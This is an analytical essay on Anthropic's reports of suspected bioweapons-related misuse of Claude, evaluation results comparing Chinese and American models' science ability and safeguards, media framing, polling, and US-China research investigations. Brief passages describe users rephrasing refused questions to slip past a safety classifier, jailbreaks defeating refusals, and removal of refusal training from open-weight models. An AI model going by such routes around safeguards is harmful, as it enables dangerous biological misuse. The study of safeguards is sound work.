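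Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that gain-of-function research at a military institution is "concerning". Koblentz answered that the US military also conducts and sponsors research on infectious diseases that could affect its troops. That role may grow, because a new agreement could give the Pentagon up to $2 billion that now goes to the National Institutes of Health, according to Gounder. Anyone who treats all military virology as a sign of a weapons programme would have to suspect the United States too. It might be more reasonable to suspect only work that makes a virus spread better, since military laboratories have a less obvious reason to do that than to develop vaccines for soldiers.

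Anthropic's own rules explain much of the concealment, which sounds like the most damning of the signs. Nobody in a blocked country can use Claude openly, even for harmless purposes.

For example, suppose that one in 100 biologists who use Claude from a blocked country works on weapons. All 100 have to hide their location, so finding that one of them has done so leaves the chance that this person works on weapons at 1%. Now suppose the same proportion holds in a country where anyone may use Claude, and that 80% of the weapons scientists but only 5% of the others disguise who they are. In that country, finding that a biologist has used a disguise raises the chance from 1% to about 14%.

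A regional ban does not explain all of the concealment. One researcher's progress reports were vague about which toxin they described, and in the chikungunya case, later research papers described changes to the virus in terms of lost functions rather than gained ones. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme. But the safety classifier also gives honest scientists a motive for concealment, since a virologist whose questions keep being refused will learn to phrase them more innocently. The operator of the unauthorised service treated the refusals as an annoyance to academic customers, which fits that explanation. The vague progress reports are harder to explain this way, because the classifier was letting most of that researcher's work through. They might be due to commercial secrecy, a rule about classified work, or something worse, such as a weapons programme.

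Anthropic argued that apparently innocent research should not reassure us, because competent weapons developers will not announce their plans and the scientists themselves may not know them. In the Soviet Biopreparat programme, most of the researchers thought their work was basic or defensive. This is true, so neither a harmless purpose nor an honest scientist can clear a project. But if both open malice and its absence count as evidence of weapons work, no conversation with a chatbot could ever count in the user's favour. Evidence in the user's favour has to come from outside the conversation. Koblentz suggested looking at the researcher's publications and interests, the institution's connections and funding, and whatever else is known about the country's programme.

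### Thirty-five projects and no comparison

In its report, Anthropic said it had searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic did not say how many had that potential or what the projects were.

Anthropic also reported no matching search of laboratories in the United States or allied countries. Suppose seven of the 35 projects, or 20%, had raised concerns. If the same search at American universities and army laboratories also raised concerns about 20% of projects, the finding would show how much of modern biology is dual-use, rather than anything specific to rivals. If the share were 2%, the accusation would look much stronger. Anthropic's published figures are compatible with either result.

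The company could make a fairly good comparison by taking the same 30 days, removing every sign of country and institution from the project descriptions, and asking outside biologists to judge them by one standard, such as the seven outcomes in the American funding policy. Some bias would remain, because scientists who go to the trouble of reaching Claude from a blocked country may be more ambitious than their colleagues or have harder problems. Customers in allied countries might also object to the search. Even so, governments would learn more from a rough comparison than from further examples from one side.

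The sweep does help show what a policy of exclusion would stop. If most of the work at these institutions is ordinary science, a ban would mostly stop ordinary science, some of which may concern diseases that cross borders. Defenders of a ban can reply that a single weapon could do more harm than dozens of delayed projects. They may be right, but their argument then depends on how bad the worst case is and how much a ban would do to prevent it, not on any finding that most of these scientists are doing harmful work.

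### How experts read the cases

Andrew Weber read Anthropic's report before its release and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using the best models. He wanted companies to offer AI capable of such research only to trusted researchers. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, also saw the report in advance. She told Volz that it gave real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build harmful pathogens, and that they could hide behind research that looked legitimate.

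Both went further than Anthropic did. Klein said of the chikungunya case that the company did not know whether the research "was meant to be weaponised". Koblentz thought it impossible to say how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons programme, and warned against treating the cases as evidence of a secret one. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity because of the politics of the subject, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers only wanting the help their American and European colleagues already have.

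Weber and Koblentz probably disagree about how likely weapons programmes were to begin with, not about the cases themselves. Weber believes that Russia, China and North Korea all have programmes, so he sees weapons developers, while Koblentz first wants to see evidence of a programme. If what Anthropic saw is twice as likely when a laboratory works on weapons as when it does not, a reader who put the chance of weapons work at 50% beforehand should raise it to 67%, and one who began at 5% should raise it to just under 10%. Both readers would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence and would still disagree about as much as before.

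Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publicly reporting them, but pointed out that it did so voluntarily. No US government policy requires anyone to assess the most capable AI models, or specialised biological ones, for dangers of this sort. That gap exists whoever the scientists were, and American officials could close it without resolving any questions about a rival state.

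Anthropic's reasons for caution had more to do with its models than with the users' countries. Tests in 2025 had shown that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well short of being able to give a skilled scientist meaningful help with dangerous research, but the company could no longer say this of its newer models. It could not tell good intentions from bad ones in highly technical work, and missing a real plot might be catastrophic, so it preferred to ban too many users rather than too few. It also concluded that filters alone could not solve the problem, and that it should offer the most powerful biological abilities only through programmes that check who the users are.

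This is a sound way to run a service, because a scientist banned by mistake loses some time, while a missed weapon could kill a great many people. Even a small suspicion can therefore justify a ban, but it doesn't justify calling someone a weapons developer. Officials and commentators who treat a list of banned accounts as a list of culprits are relying on a standard of proof meant for bans, where wrongly suspecting someone does little harm.

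Checking users could also exclude people whom nobody suspects. A virologist at a public health laboratory in a blocked country may have excellent credentials but no way to present them. A few such scientists might get in if the trusted programmes admit individuals based on their institution's record, but none will if the programmes exclude everyone in blocked countries.

Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and has taken a position on China. In an essay on two possible outcomes by 2028, it argued that democracies must lead in AI and that the United States should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The competition and the policy position don't make the cases false, and a company trying to stir up alarm would be unlikely to have withheld the countries' names or volunteered that most of the work in its sweep was ordinary. But both are reasons for someone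 outside the company to examine the records.

### What Washington says about state programmes

If how we interpret the cases depends on whether the state has a weapons programme, official assessments matter a great deal. The U.S. State Department's April 2025 arms control compliance report (2025) has separate sections on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the Biological Weapons Convention. According to The Washington Times (2025), its main finding on China was that the Chinese military had continued biological and toxin research with potential military applications in 2024 and was using AI in that work. The department also had concerns about research in the other three countries.

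The department has not always made the same charge against each country. Members of the U.S. Congress later quoted its 2021 finding that Russia "maintains an offensive BW [biological weapons] program" and is violating Articles I and II of the convention. Article I contains the treaty's basic ban, and Article II requires members to destroy any weapons they have or convert them to peaceful use.

The department has used more careful language about China. In 2022, according to The Washington Times (2022), it said that China had carried out offensive work until 1987 and had not disclosed the full extent of it for years. China joined the convention in 1984, so if this is right, it broke the treaty for about three years. The department's only statement about the present was that China engaged in activities with dual-use applications, which "raise concerns". Research with potential military applications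 could include a vaccine for soldiers. Weber's statement that China continues to develop prohibited weapons is therefore stronger than what his former government said publicly. He may have reasons that he cannot publish, but outsiders cannot judge them.

The cases and the official findings are also less independent than they look. Anthropic explained its worry about the venom researcher by citing international compliance assessments, which had already raised concerns about work on those toxins in the same location and about the use of AI for weapons based on them. An analyst who then used the case to confirm such an assessment would be counting the same evidence twice.

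China and Russia deny that they have offensive programmes, and Russian state media also accuse the United States of having one. Sputnik's *US’ Biolab Network Used to Target Enemies Worldwide* (June 2026), for example, quotes an activist who calls laboratories in Ukraine bioweapons sites run by the US military. It also presents remarks by the US director of national intelligence as confirmation of what Russian officers had alleged. An activist's assertion in a state outlet is evidence that Russia is making the charge, but does little to show that the charge is true. The American findings on Russia deserve more weight because they set out a specific breach of specific articles and come from a department that has distinguished between stronger and weaker cases. However, like the Russian charges, they give readers conclusions without the intelligence behind them.

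An innocent state would issue the same denials as a guilty one, so conduct is slightly better evidence. By 2022, Chinese officials had refused for two years in a row to meet American officials about these concerns. A government with something to hide would refuse, but so might one that expected a lecture. If the State Department is right that China hid a programme in the 1980s, some of the secrecy came long before anyone was arguing about AI. That order of events fits the deterrence model better than the spiral model, although it does little to explain why Chinese officials refused to meet in the 2020s.

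### Amodei's warning and Beijing's replies

Two days after Anthropic published its cases, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He warned of "grave danger for the United States and the world" if China took the lead in AI, and he wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wrote that the slowdown would require cooperation with China.

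Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on Monday 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The day before, the state-run Global Times had dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for AI, evidently seeing the talk of safety as cover for containing China.

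This case is a poor test of whether accusations spoil offers to cooperate, though critics of blame could cite it. Amodei's warning was about who leads in AI generally. That same week, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of copying American models, and the chip restrictions were doing material damage regardless of what anyone wrote. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute suggested to ABC News that Beijing had a practical question about what the cooperation would consist of. The United States wants help with the safety of the most advanced AI while it restricts China's access to the computers needed to build it. A politer essay with the same restrictions would not have resolved that question.

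Beijing Daily's *中方如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026) reports that a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo on 15 September how China assessed the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons. Guo said that China took the risks of AI very seriously, wanted to prevent misuse, and had published version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework the day before. He added that a few countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution on their own, and that the United Nations should be the main channel.

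In the published account, Guo never mentioned biology. He did not deny a weapons programme, accuse the Americans of one, or offer a specific joint measure. He had an opportunity to complain about biological accusations but did not, which slightly favours the view that they were not Beijing's main grievance that week. Chinese agencies released the framework, which gives new domestic guidance on AI safety, on the same day that the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. That fits the view that blame does little harm to precautions a government takes for its own sake. But the agencies must have prepared the framework well before Amodei's essay appeared, so its release can't show how they would behave after a longer quarrel.

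### How Chinese and American models compare

The second accusation, that Chinese models are a source of biological danger, is easier to test because anyone with the equipment can put the same questions to models from both countries. Amodei made a version of it early in 2025, when he said that a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was worse at withholding information useful for biological weapons than any other model Anthropic had tested. Developers have replaced their models several times since then, so his remark doesn't show how current ones behave.

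The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published more recent results in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a new model from the Beijing company Z.ai with several others. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that determine the model's behaviour and run it on their own machines.

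CAISI's assessment includes two tests of scientific knowledge. FrontierScience contains difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology, and CAISI used the part modelled on international science olympiads. GPQA Diamond contains multiple-choice questions in the same subjects, and non-experts get most of them wrong. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | FrontierScience | GPQA Diamond |
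| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Open | 74.5 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Open | 73.5 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | Closed | 79.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | Closed | 79.5 | 90.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | United States | Closed | 83.0 | 92.9 |

The gaps are small. Each FrontierScience score has a margin of about three points either way, so chance alone could explain the difference between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Only Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic had restricted access, looks clearly ahead, and only on one of the two tests. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring, it found much larger gaps in other areas. On a set of abstract puzzles, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek's model 46%. CAISI estimated that, across all subjects, the Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier, and its scale implied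 that GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the DeepSeek model's odds of solving a given task. Chinese models thus seem to be closer to American ones in scientific knowledge than in general ability, though scores on GPQA Diamond are already so high that a better model could score only slightly higher.

Neither test measures the ability to help with a weapon. Both mix biology with other sciences, and a model that can answer an exam question about cells may still be unable to help someone whose experiment has failed. The UK's AI Security Institute has looked more closely at practical help. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024, and the best were later up to 90% better than human experts at working out what had gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. The report covers the most advanced systems, whatever their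 nationality. But if Chinese models trail the leaders by less than a year, that lag is limited reassurance once the leaders have surpassed the experts. ChinaTalk goes further and describes Chinese models as comparable with the leading Western ones on tests of dual-use biology, with much weaker safeguards.

CAISI tested the models' safeguards with a private set of sensitive biological questions, recording how often the models complied fully and how much relevant detail they gave. GLM-5.2 complied more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to bypass a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 resisted them moderately well, and its answers to jailbroken questions were often less detailed.

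CAISI measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a long, confident, wrong answer would count against a model as much as a correct one. Since the questions are private, Chinese scientists cannot repeat the test or dispute the choice of questions. Keeping dangerous questions secret is sensible, but it means Beijing would have to trust an American agency to accept the finding.

CAISI also tested the American and Chinese models under different conditions. It tested the American models as the public gets them, including any outside filters their developers had added. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without such filters, as a private user would. This set-up was right for finding out what a malicious person could obtain, but it is less useful for judging whether Chinese developers care about safety, because Z.ai or DeepSeek may filter requests on their own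 services, which CAISI did not test.

Refusals are a weak protection when a model's weights are open, because a user who runs the model privately can remove its tendency to refuse. CAISI therefore treated its results as a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. Even if Z.ai had trained the model to refuse every dangerous question in the set, a determined user could have undone that training. Such training is still worthwhile because it stops careless and unskilled users.

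Anthropic says that since February it has found further covert campaigns by seven laboratories based in China to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Its research suggests that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the answers contain little biology, because general reasoning carries over but safeguards do not. China's Commerce Ministry called similar charges by the American government groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. If Anthropic is right, some of the danger in Chinese models came from American capability, and calling it Chinese leaves out that origin.

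These results weaken the case for relying on exclusion alone. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as about equal in general ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A weapons scientist whom Anthropic shuts out can run such a model at home, where no company will see the questions. Exclusion therefore delays that scientist by some months, and perhaps longer in biology if the best American models pull ahead there. It also deprives American companies of the view into foreign laboratories that they had in the September cases. That view was useful, since Anthropic itself argues that AI companies now see threats that governments miss.

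Newer models have since appeared, including GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026, according to NIST, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, focusing on hacking, and found that its safeguards did not prevent attempts at offensive hacking. This does not establish how the model would handle biological requests, because a model may refuse some kinds of requests and not others. GLM-5.2, for example, refused openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused the practical tasks of building an attack.

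A better experiment would add American open-weight models to the biological safeguards test. All the American models in CAISI's comparison were closed and all the Chinese ones were open, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to country and how much to open release. If American open models complied about as often as GLM-5.2, it would make sense for policy to target open release in both countries. If they refused far more often, there would be good reason to press Chinese developers in particular. Those developers would have to agree to change what they do before each release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

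## Studies of news coverage, policy language and public opinion

Anthropic withheld the countries in its five biological cases, so readers who associate a country with them must have got the idea elsewhere, most obviously from news stories and official speeches. Researchers have measured how often such stories and speeches present AI as a contest between states, and pollsters have asked how people who fear China feel about working with it. Most of this research concerns AI or China in general, not biology.

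### How often journalists describe a race

For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched 7.9 million English-language articles that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI, then used a computer to look for terms such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "Sputnik" within 20 characters of the mention. They took these terms as signs of a competition frame, which describes AI development as a race between two or more actors.

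Only 1.3% of the AI articles in 2020 contained the frame, but it was still more common than the other three frames in the study, which concerned killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush. More than 95% of the articles used none of the four, often because they were plain financial reporting.

The 1.3% includes races between companies, so only part of it concerns rival states. Google was the organisation these articles mentioned most, while foreign governments made up only 1.4% of all mentions of organisations. About 30% of the occurrences came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute company press releases, so some may be firms promoting the strategic advantage their AI gives customers. But the search would also have missed an article about China using AI to overtake the United States if none of the listed terms appeared near "AI", so it could have overstated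 or understated the true share.

CSET's earlier study, *Mainframes*, examined how writers used the competition frame in more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. They mostly used it to explain the state of the world. They less often used it to call for a change or criticised the frame itself, though both were becoming more common. Both were also more common in Defense One, which mixes opinion with news for a specialist audience, than in Reuters.

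In both studies, the share of AI articles using the frame peaked in 2015. Imbrie and colleagues still warned that general news outlets were converging on the frame, and that this could undermine joint work on AI standards and testing. Their warning is a conjecture because they did not measure any joint work.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) analysed 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release. The articles came from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The study used two language models to summarise the moral of each story in a sentence and reduce it to keywords. The morals of North American stories leaned towards risk, greed and scepticism, and featured collaboration and cooperation less than those from the other regions.

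The North American stories put less emphasis on competitiveness as well as cooperation, so reporters had apparently not replaced cooperation with rivalry. This weakens the apparent support for the critics of blame. When Piper and Pearman allowed for negative tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. North American news was negative in general, and AI coverage was less so. They estimated that 33% of the region's articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of a sample of its other articles. They did not code whether a story blamed a rival state.

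None of these researchers looked separately at biotechnology or the origin of COVID-19. Their low figures may not apply to those subjects, because coverage of them often focuses on which state is to blame.

### What officials say about the race

Product news makes up much of the coverage of AI, so a frame could be rare in the press and still dominate policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents the race with China as a tool that officials and companies use against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The article argues that such talk limits rules at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. The quotations show that politicians cite the race when they oppose regulation, but not that this changes the outcome, since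 a senator who dislikes regulation would probably oppose it without China.

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) offers more evidence about cause and effect. The study used a language model to classify over 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025 by how each side described the other. The American documents became lastingly adversarial in March 2018 and the Chinese documents in May 2019. Confrontational American statements predicted a harder Chinese posture, but Chinese documents about national pride, capability or interests did not.

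This order of events fits the spiral model. However, Washington also announced tariffs on Chinese goods in March 2018 and put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019. Beijing may have been responding to these measures, with the American statements only a sign of them. The study also tracks posture, not laboratory visits or shared data, and scientists can keep cooperating while their governments insult each other.

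### One report in four news outlets

News stories published on 10 and 11 September 2026 about Anthropic's report show how a country can become associated with a biological case even when nobody says anything false.

In the Associated Press article *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Ortutay (2026) attributed the biological work to "unnamed actors" and named Russia, Iran and Turkey only in connection with networks of fake social media accounts. In the CNN article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips (2026) reported that the company had not identified the countries or institutions.

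Volz also reported in the New York Times that Anthropic had withheld the countries' names. But his article ends with Andrew Weber's remark about prohibited weapons work in Russia, China and North Korea. A reader could easily conclude that the five cases came from those three countries, though neither man said so.

The fourth headline, from Fox Business, reads "Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons development ...". In the article, the Iran-linked cases are influence campaigns, surveillance and research on American naval forces. The Iranian operations Anthropic described include profiling Israelis and Jewish organisations abroad, compiling targeting handbooks on US ships, and building spyware to use against people in Iran, none of which was biological. Someone who saw only the headline could think that Iran had tried to make biological weapons with Claude.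 The article would not fully correct this impression, because it separates the Iran-linked cases from the biological ones but omits that Anthropic withheld the countries in the biological cases.

Four articles are too few to establish a pattern, though they can illustrate one. Those by Volz, Ortutay and Fox Business do not mention any joint biosafety work between rivals. This only weakly supports the claim that the framing hides such work, since a reporter would have little reason to mention a laboratory manual in a short news story about banned accounts. Stories about a meeting between Trump and Xi would be a fairer test.

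In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, a speaker says that Chinese and American experts have "quietly" continued unofficial talks, known as Track II, on subjects including AI and biology. The speaker thinks people often overlook these talks because of the focus on competition. The experts may also have chosen to avoid publicity. If they speak more freely when nobody reports what they say, the lack of coverage helps them cooperate.

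### Fear of China and support for cooperation

The share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of China rose from 35% in 2005 to 77% in 2025, according to Pew surveys cited by Bick (2026) in Northwest Asian Weekly. If disliking a country led people directly to oppose working with it, few Americans would now support cooperation with China.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found in July 2025 that a majority of Americans favoured cooperation and engagement with China, although Republicans still wanted to focus on limiting its rise. *Americans favor cooperation with China despite Washington's tough approach* (Committee of 100, 2026) reports that 65% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans wanted their government to work more closely with China's. Only 23% of Americans, but 34% of Republicans, supported banning Chinese researchers from American institutions. The Committee of 100,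 an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, has an interest in such a result, but the Chicago Council also found majority support for cooperation.

Many Americans also want their country to lead the world in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said U.S. leadership in AI was extremely or very important, while 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), a survey of 2,000 Americans, 38% chose the highest point on the scale when asked how concerned they would be if China took the lead. People who knew more about AI were no more or less worried than others. RAND concluded that the worry comes from broader views of China, not from fears about AI.

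When Change Research asked voters in April 2026 to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China, most chose stricter rules.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a choice experiment in seven countries. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. In the two leading AI countries, American respondents had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Rivalry might explain this difference, but so might the greater confidence that people in leading countries have in their own rules.

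These polls make it hard to argue that public hostility prevents joint biosafety work. But "cooperation" is easy to support in a survey, and someone who wants closer work on shared problems may still object to showing Chinese scientists how an American laboratory tests an AI model for biological risks.

### What messages change

Experiments randomly assign messages to people, so they can separate a message's effect from people's existing views in a way that polls cannot. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early example in 2019, in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, based on a survey of 2,000 Americans.

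All the respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three short articles:

- A security official urged the United States to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The same warning appeared with an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people.

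Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse. They also said whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

The article about staying ahead of China had little effect on support for either military investment in AI or cooperation. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but none of the articles clearly changed support for cooperation. That includes Hawking's appeal, which suggests that a gentler message may not be enough. Respondents' views on the two policies were almost unrelated, with a correlation of only −0.05 according to GovAI's *Appendix C*, so they did not treat the policies as opposites.

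These null results do not rule out a modest effect, because with roughly 500 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of about six percentage points between two groups. They also do not show how reading about an arms race affected people's views, since even the comparison group read about one.

A later experiment, reported in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States*, did find that threat messages had an effect. Reminders of the threat from China made Democrats and Republicans more assertive on foreign policy by about the same amount, whoever delivered them. But voters who want a more assertive foreign policy may still support cooperation on biosafety. For example, a voter may want more warships in the Pacific and also want Chinese DNA suppliers to check their customers.

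The wording of an accusation can affect who gets the blame. The Committee of 100 and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, showed people fictional news excerpts about the theft of American companies' intellectual property. Some excerpts blamed "China" and others "the Chinese government". Bick reports that 14% of those who read "China" had a favourable view of Chinese immigrants, compared with 28% of those who read "the Chinese government". In the first group, 11% thought that people of Chinese descent in the United States were more loyal to the United States than to China, compared with 21% in the second.

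This suggests that an official who suspects a particular military institute might spare other Chinese scientists some of the suspicion by naming the institute instead of the country. But Bick does not report how many people took part, and the experiment did not measure support for joint research. It also did not compare either accusation with making no accusation, so it cannot show how much harm the more precise one does.

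### Reactions to a Chinese partner

Alexander Furnas, Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and Dashun Wang surveyed people much closer to the decisions. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, from Stanford's centre on China's economy (SCCEI), summarises their two experiments. Scientists and members of the policy community read a hypothetical grant proposal to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research. The proposal was unclassified and had passed peer review, and only the foreign partner's country varied between versions.

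| Respondents | Partner's country | Would fund without conditions | Would reject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7,154 scientists | Germany | 48% | 1.9% |
| 7,154 scientists | China | 30% | 4.5% |
| 1,249 policy experts | Germany | 68% | 2.3% |
| 1,249 policy experts | China | 28% | 12.6% |

The rest would fund the project with conditions. The condition scientists most often wanted for a Chinese partner was no military affiliation.

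The proposals covered batteries, biotechnology, robotics and environmental science, and the gap between the countries was similar in all four. If respondents had worried only about giving away dangerous knowledge, the gap should have been much smaller in environmental science than in biotechnology. They seem to have reacted mainly to the partner, as critics of blaming rival states would predict. But few refused outright, and a rule against military partners is the sort of safeguard that lets a project go ahead.

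The experiment cannot show that accusations caused the gap, because it varied the partner's country, not what anyone said about that country. Years of accusations may have influenced respondents, but they may instead have judged the Chinese government by its own conduct or expected trouble from American funding rules. Some of the gap may also reflect special trust in Germans, since Germany is a close ally. A partner in Brazil or India would have made a useful comparison. Only about 3% of the invited scientists ended up in the sample.

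Choice experiments on COVID-19 vaccines have a similar limit. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and colleagues asked American adults to choose between hypothetical vaccines that differed in effectiveness, side effects, country of origin and other features. People were less likely to choose a Chinese vaccine than an otherwise identical American one, so origin can matter even when the product protects the person choosing it. But people who preferred the American vaccine might well accept a Chinese one if it were the only one available, and they might still want the two countries to share data on side effects.

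### From survey answers to decisions

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether blaming a rival state for AI-related biological risk changes support for joint biosafety work. Experiments on related subjects would be weak evidence even if they had found larger effects, because most of them record what people say minutes after reading a message, and the effect may be gone by the next day. An official deciding whether to continue a joint project also has to consider legal advice, intelligence, the budget and the wishes of superiors. A virologist may care most about who has the right samples and whether working with a foreign partner would lose her a grant.

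Survey experiments could also miss a large effect of blame on actual decisions. Reading one paragraph in a questionnaire is very different from hearing accusations for ten years, and people in the comparison group have heard them too. An extra message may change little because earlier ones have already shaped respondents' opinions.

A more direct experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give grant reviewers and health officials a short account of the chikungunya case, randomly varying whether it named China, mentioned an unnamed foreign military, or gave no country. They could then ask whether respondents supported sharing accident reports, adopting a common standard for checking DNA orders, and testing AI models jointly, and repeat the questions a month later. If naming China reduced support only for joint model tests, respondents would be distinguishing risky cooperation from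 harmless cooperation, as defenders of restrictions hope. If it reduced support for sharing accident reports just as much, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

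## Investigations, funding rules and the record of joint research

Survey respondents risk nothing when they approve or reject a Chinese partner, but since 2018 American life scientists facing the same choice have had their grants, and sometimes their jobs, at stake. Some of the results are visible in their publications.

On 20 August 2018 Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote to American universities asking them to look into foreign influence on research and undisclosed foreign funding. NIH pays for much of the country's medical research, so universities took the letter seriously. Over the next few years NIH contacted universities about hundreds of scientists, mostly because they had left foreign support out of grant applications. The investigations did not formally single out any country, but about 90% of the scientists in the cases disclosed by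 July 2021 had received resources from China or been active there, as Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*.

That November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, with the stated goal of preventing Chinese economic espionage. Few of the cases included espionage charges. Many concerned researchers who had not disclosed all their Chinese affiliations and income, according to *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025). By 2022 the department had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen of them, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022). Federal agents arrested one of them, the MIT engineer Gang Chen, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed, and a year later prosecutors dropped every charge. Nearly 90% of the people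 charged under the initiative were of Chinese heritage, Fortune (2024) reports, and the Biden administration ended it in February 2022, calling it "not the right approach".

Researchers can estimate how the two programmes affected joint work because both began on known dates and threatened some scientists much more than others. Neither programme was about biological weapons or laboratory accidents.

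### How to compare two groups before and after

Suppose that biologists with Chinese partners each get 300 citations for the papers they publish in a typical year before the investigations, and 120 for those they publish in a typical year afterwards. Some of this drop is expected, because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. Biologists whose foreign partners all work outside China drop from 100 to 50. If the first group's citations had also halved, they would have fallen to 150. The remaining shortfall of 30 citations, or 20% of 150, is due to something that did not affect the second group.

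Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effects of lasting differences between the groups, such as one group's greater talent, and of any shock that affects both equally. The estimate is wrong if something besides the investigations affected only one group in the same years.

Jia and colleagues used it on American life scientists who led research groups. They took publications from PubMed, an index of medical and life-science papers, and author and citation data from Dimensions, a larger database. The exposed group was the 35,140 scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 scientists who had published with partners in other foreign countries and had no Chinese co-authors up to 2018. The researchers compared 2015–2018 with 2019–2021.

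The real averages resemble the invented ones. Citations per scientist fell from 384 to 147 in the exposed group and from 114 to 48 in the comparison group. If the exposed group's average had fallen by the same proportion as the comparison group's, it would have been about 161, so the actual average was roughly 9% lower than expected.

### What happened to scientists with Chinese partners

For their main estimates, Jia and colleagues also weighted the comparison group to resemble the exposed group in earlier output, citations, NIH support and the share of Asian scientists. The table shows the results as approximate percentages, with 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors.

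| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PubMed papers | −2.1% | −3.1% to −1.1% |
| Citations to PubMed papers | −10.1% | −12.5% to −7.7% |
| Other papers | +1.4% | −0.2% to +3.0% |
| Citations to other papers | −5.7% | −8.4% to −3.0% |
| All papers | −1.1% | −2.3% to +0.1% |
| Citations to all papers | −10.5% | −12.9% to −8.1% |

The scientists published almost as much as before, but other researchers cited their work less. The exposed group also published less with Chinese partners and did not make up for it by working more with people elsewhere.

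These ranges account only for chance, but the estimates also depend on the choice of method. Before Jia and colleagues adjusted for earlier productivity and ethnicity, their estimate for PubMed citations was nearly twice as large. The exposed scientists also started with more than three times as many citations as the other group. If the groups differed in other ways that the researchers could not measure, the true effect could be smaller or larger than 10%.

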